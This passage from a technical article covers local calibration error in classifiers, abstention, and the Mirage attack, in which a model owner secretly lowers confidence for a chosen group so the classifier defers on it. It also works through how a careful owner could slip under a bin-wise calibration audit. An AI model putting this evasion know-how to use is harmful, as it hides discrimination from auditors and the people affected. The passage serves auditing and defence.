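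Neither text calls for developers to search for the worst-calibrated region, and a subgroup analysis can leave out calibration. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, a study of nursing home residents, reports calibration curves and ECE for the whole population but bases its subgroup analyses on AUC. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Halving every predicted risk in a subgroup would therefore leave the AUC within that subgroup unchanged.

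### Classifiers that abstain

When a classifier can abstain, local calibration errors affect which inputs it answers. In the opening example, the overall accuracy at confidence 0.95 is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.9475. Isotonic regression or histogram binning would therefore lower every confidence to about 0.9475, and the system would still answer in the region where its accuracy is only 0.70.

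Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study this problem for classifiers that answer a fixed share of inputs, starting with the highest scores. Part of the shortfall from ideal performance is the ranking error, which is the accuracy on the best possible set of that size minus the accuracy on the set the classifier answers. In the earlier example with two kinds of input at confidence 0.8, answering a random half gives an accuracy of 0.80 and answering only the more reliable kind gives 0.95, so the ranking error is 0.15.

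Recalibration that never reverses the order of two scores does little to reduce this error. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, only methods that used richer information about the inputs improved the ordering substantially. This is a reason to measure local calibration even if the final system never shows anyone its confidence.

### When the owner lowers confidence on purpose

The owner of a classifier can also use abstention to discriminate. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a lender that labels certain applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a burdensome review instead of openly rejecting them. They prove that an owner can build a neural network that changes confidence in a chosen region without changing any other output.

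Their practical attack, Mirage, trains the network as usual outside the chosen region. Inside it, training pulls the probabilities towards

$$\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}\ \text{ for the true label},\qquad \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}\ \text{ for every other label},$$

where $C$ is the number of labels and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The true label keeps a slight lead, so accuracy hardly changes. In one experiment, a classifier sorted photographs into 20 categories, and the attack targeted willow trees, which made up 1% of the images. With $\varepsilon=0.15$, the target confidence was 0.19. Accuracy on willows stayed at about 92%, and overall accuracy went from 83.98% to 83.92%, so an audit of accuracy would have found nothing.

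Rabanser and colleagues' defence measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in every confidence bin on a reference dataset, and raises an alarm if any gap exceeds a set tolerance. In the willow experiment, the gap in the targeted bin was 0.58. A cryptographic proof assures the auditor that the owner ran the real model, without revealing its parameters. On tabular data, the proof took less than a second per case. For the larger image network, they estimate 333 seconds per image, so 10,000 images would take more than a month without parallel computation.

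ECE also rose in the willow experiment, from 0.066 to 0.182, but an auditor should not rely on such a rise. Changing the outputs for 1% of images can change ECE by at most about 0.02, so most of the rise must have come from elsewhere, probably from the training's side effects on other images. An owner who avoided those side effects would barely change ECE.

A careful owner could also evade the check on confidence bins. Suppose a region with 1% of cases has confidence and accuracy of 0.95, and the owner lowers its confidence to 0.85, below the 0.9 threshold, so that the system defers. Another 10% of cases already have confidence 0.85, and the classifier is right on 85% of them. Confidence matches accuracy in all other cases.

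| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the region | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.001 |
| MCE | 0 | 0.009 |
| MLCE, if the features separate the region | 0 | 0.10 |

The honest cases in the same bin reduce the gap to 0.10/11, or about 0.009, so only the local measure shows the change clearly. An auditor who already suspects a particular group can get the same result by comparing confidence with accuracy for that group's cases in the bin.

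All of these calibration checks need reference data from the region. Detection steadily worsened as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases from the reference set. An alarm does not prove bad intent, because ordinary training can also leave a classifier underconfident in a region.

### What a usable report states

The MLCE value alone is not enough to make any of the decisions above. The invented report below describes the region from the opening example, tested on 20,000 images.

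| Item | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | Last hidden layer of a separate image network, reduced to 50 dimensions with PCA | Another feature map may find another region |
| Kernel, bandwidth and bins | Laplacian, 0.4, 15 equal-width bins, with results at 0.2 and 0.8 as well | They set the size of the neighbourhood |
| Error and direction | Overconfident by 0.25 (confidence 0.95, accuracy 0.70) | Overconfidence causes wrong answers, underconfidence needless deferrals |
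| Effective sample size | 200 | It determines the noise in the estimate |
| Share of traffic | 1% in testing, 20% at one clinic | It converts a local loss into a total loss |
| Perfect-calibration baseline | 0.05 for MLCE, 0.012 for average LCE | Chance alone produces errors of this size |
| Average LCE | 0.015 | It distinguishes a local problem from a general one |

A kernel neighbourhood has no sharp boundary, so the evaluator must define which inputs count toward the region's share. One option is to count the inputs in the same confidence bin whose kernel weight at the worst anchor is at least 0.5. The evaluator should measure the error on fresh cases that were not used to find the region, and report an interval. With 200 fresh cases, the interval would run from about 0.19 to 0.31. If the report includes a few typical inputs from the region, a site can estimate its own share.
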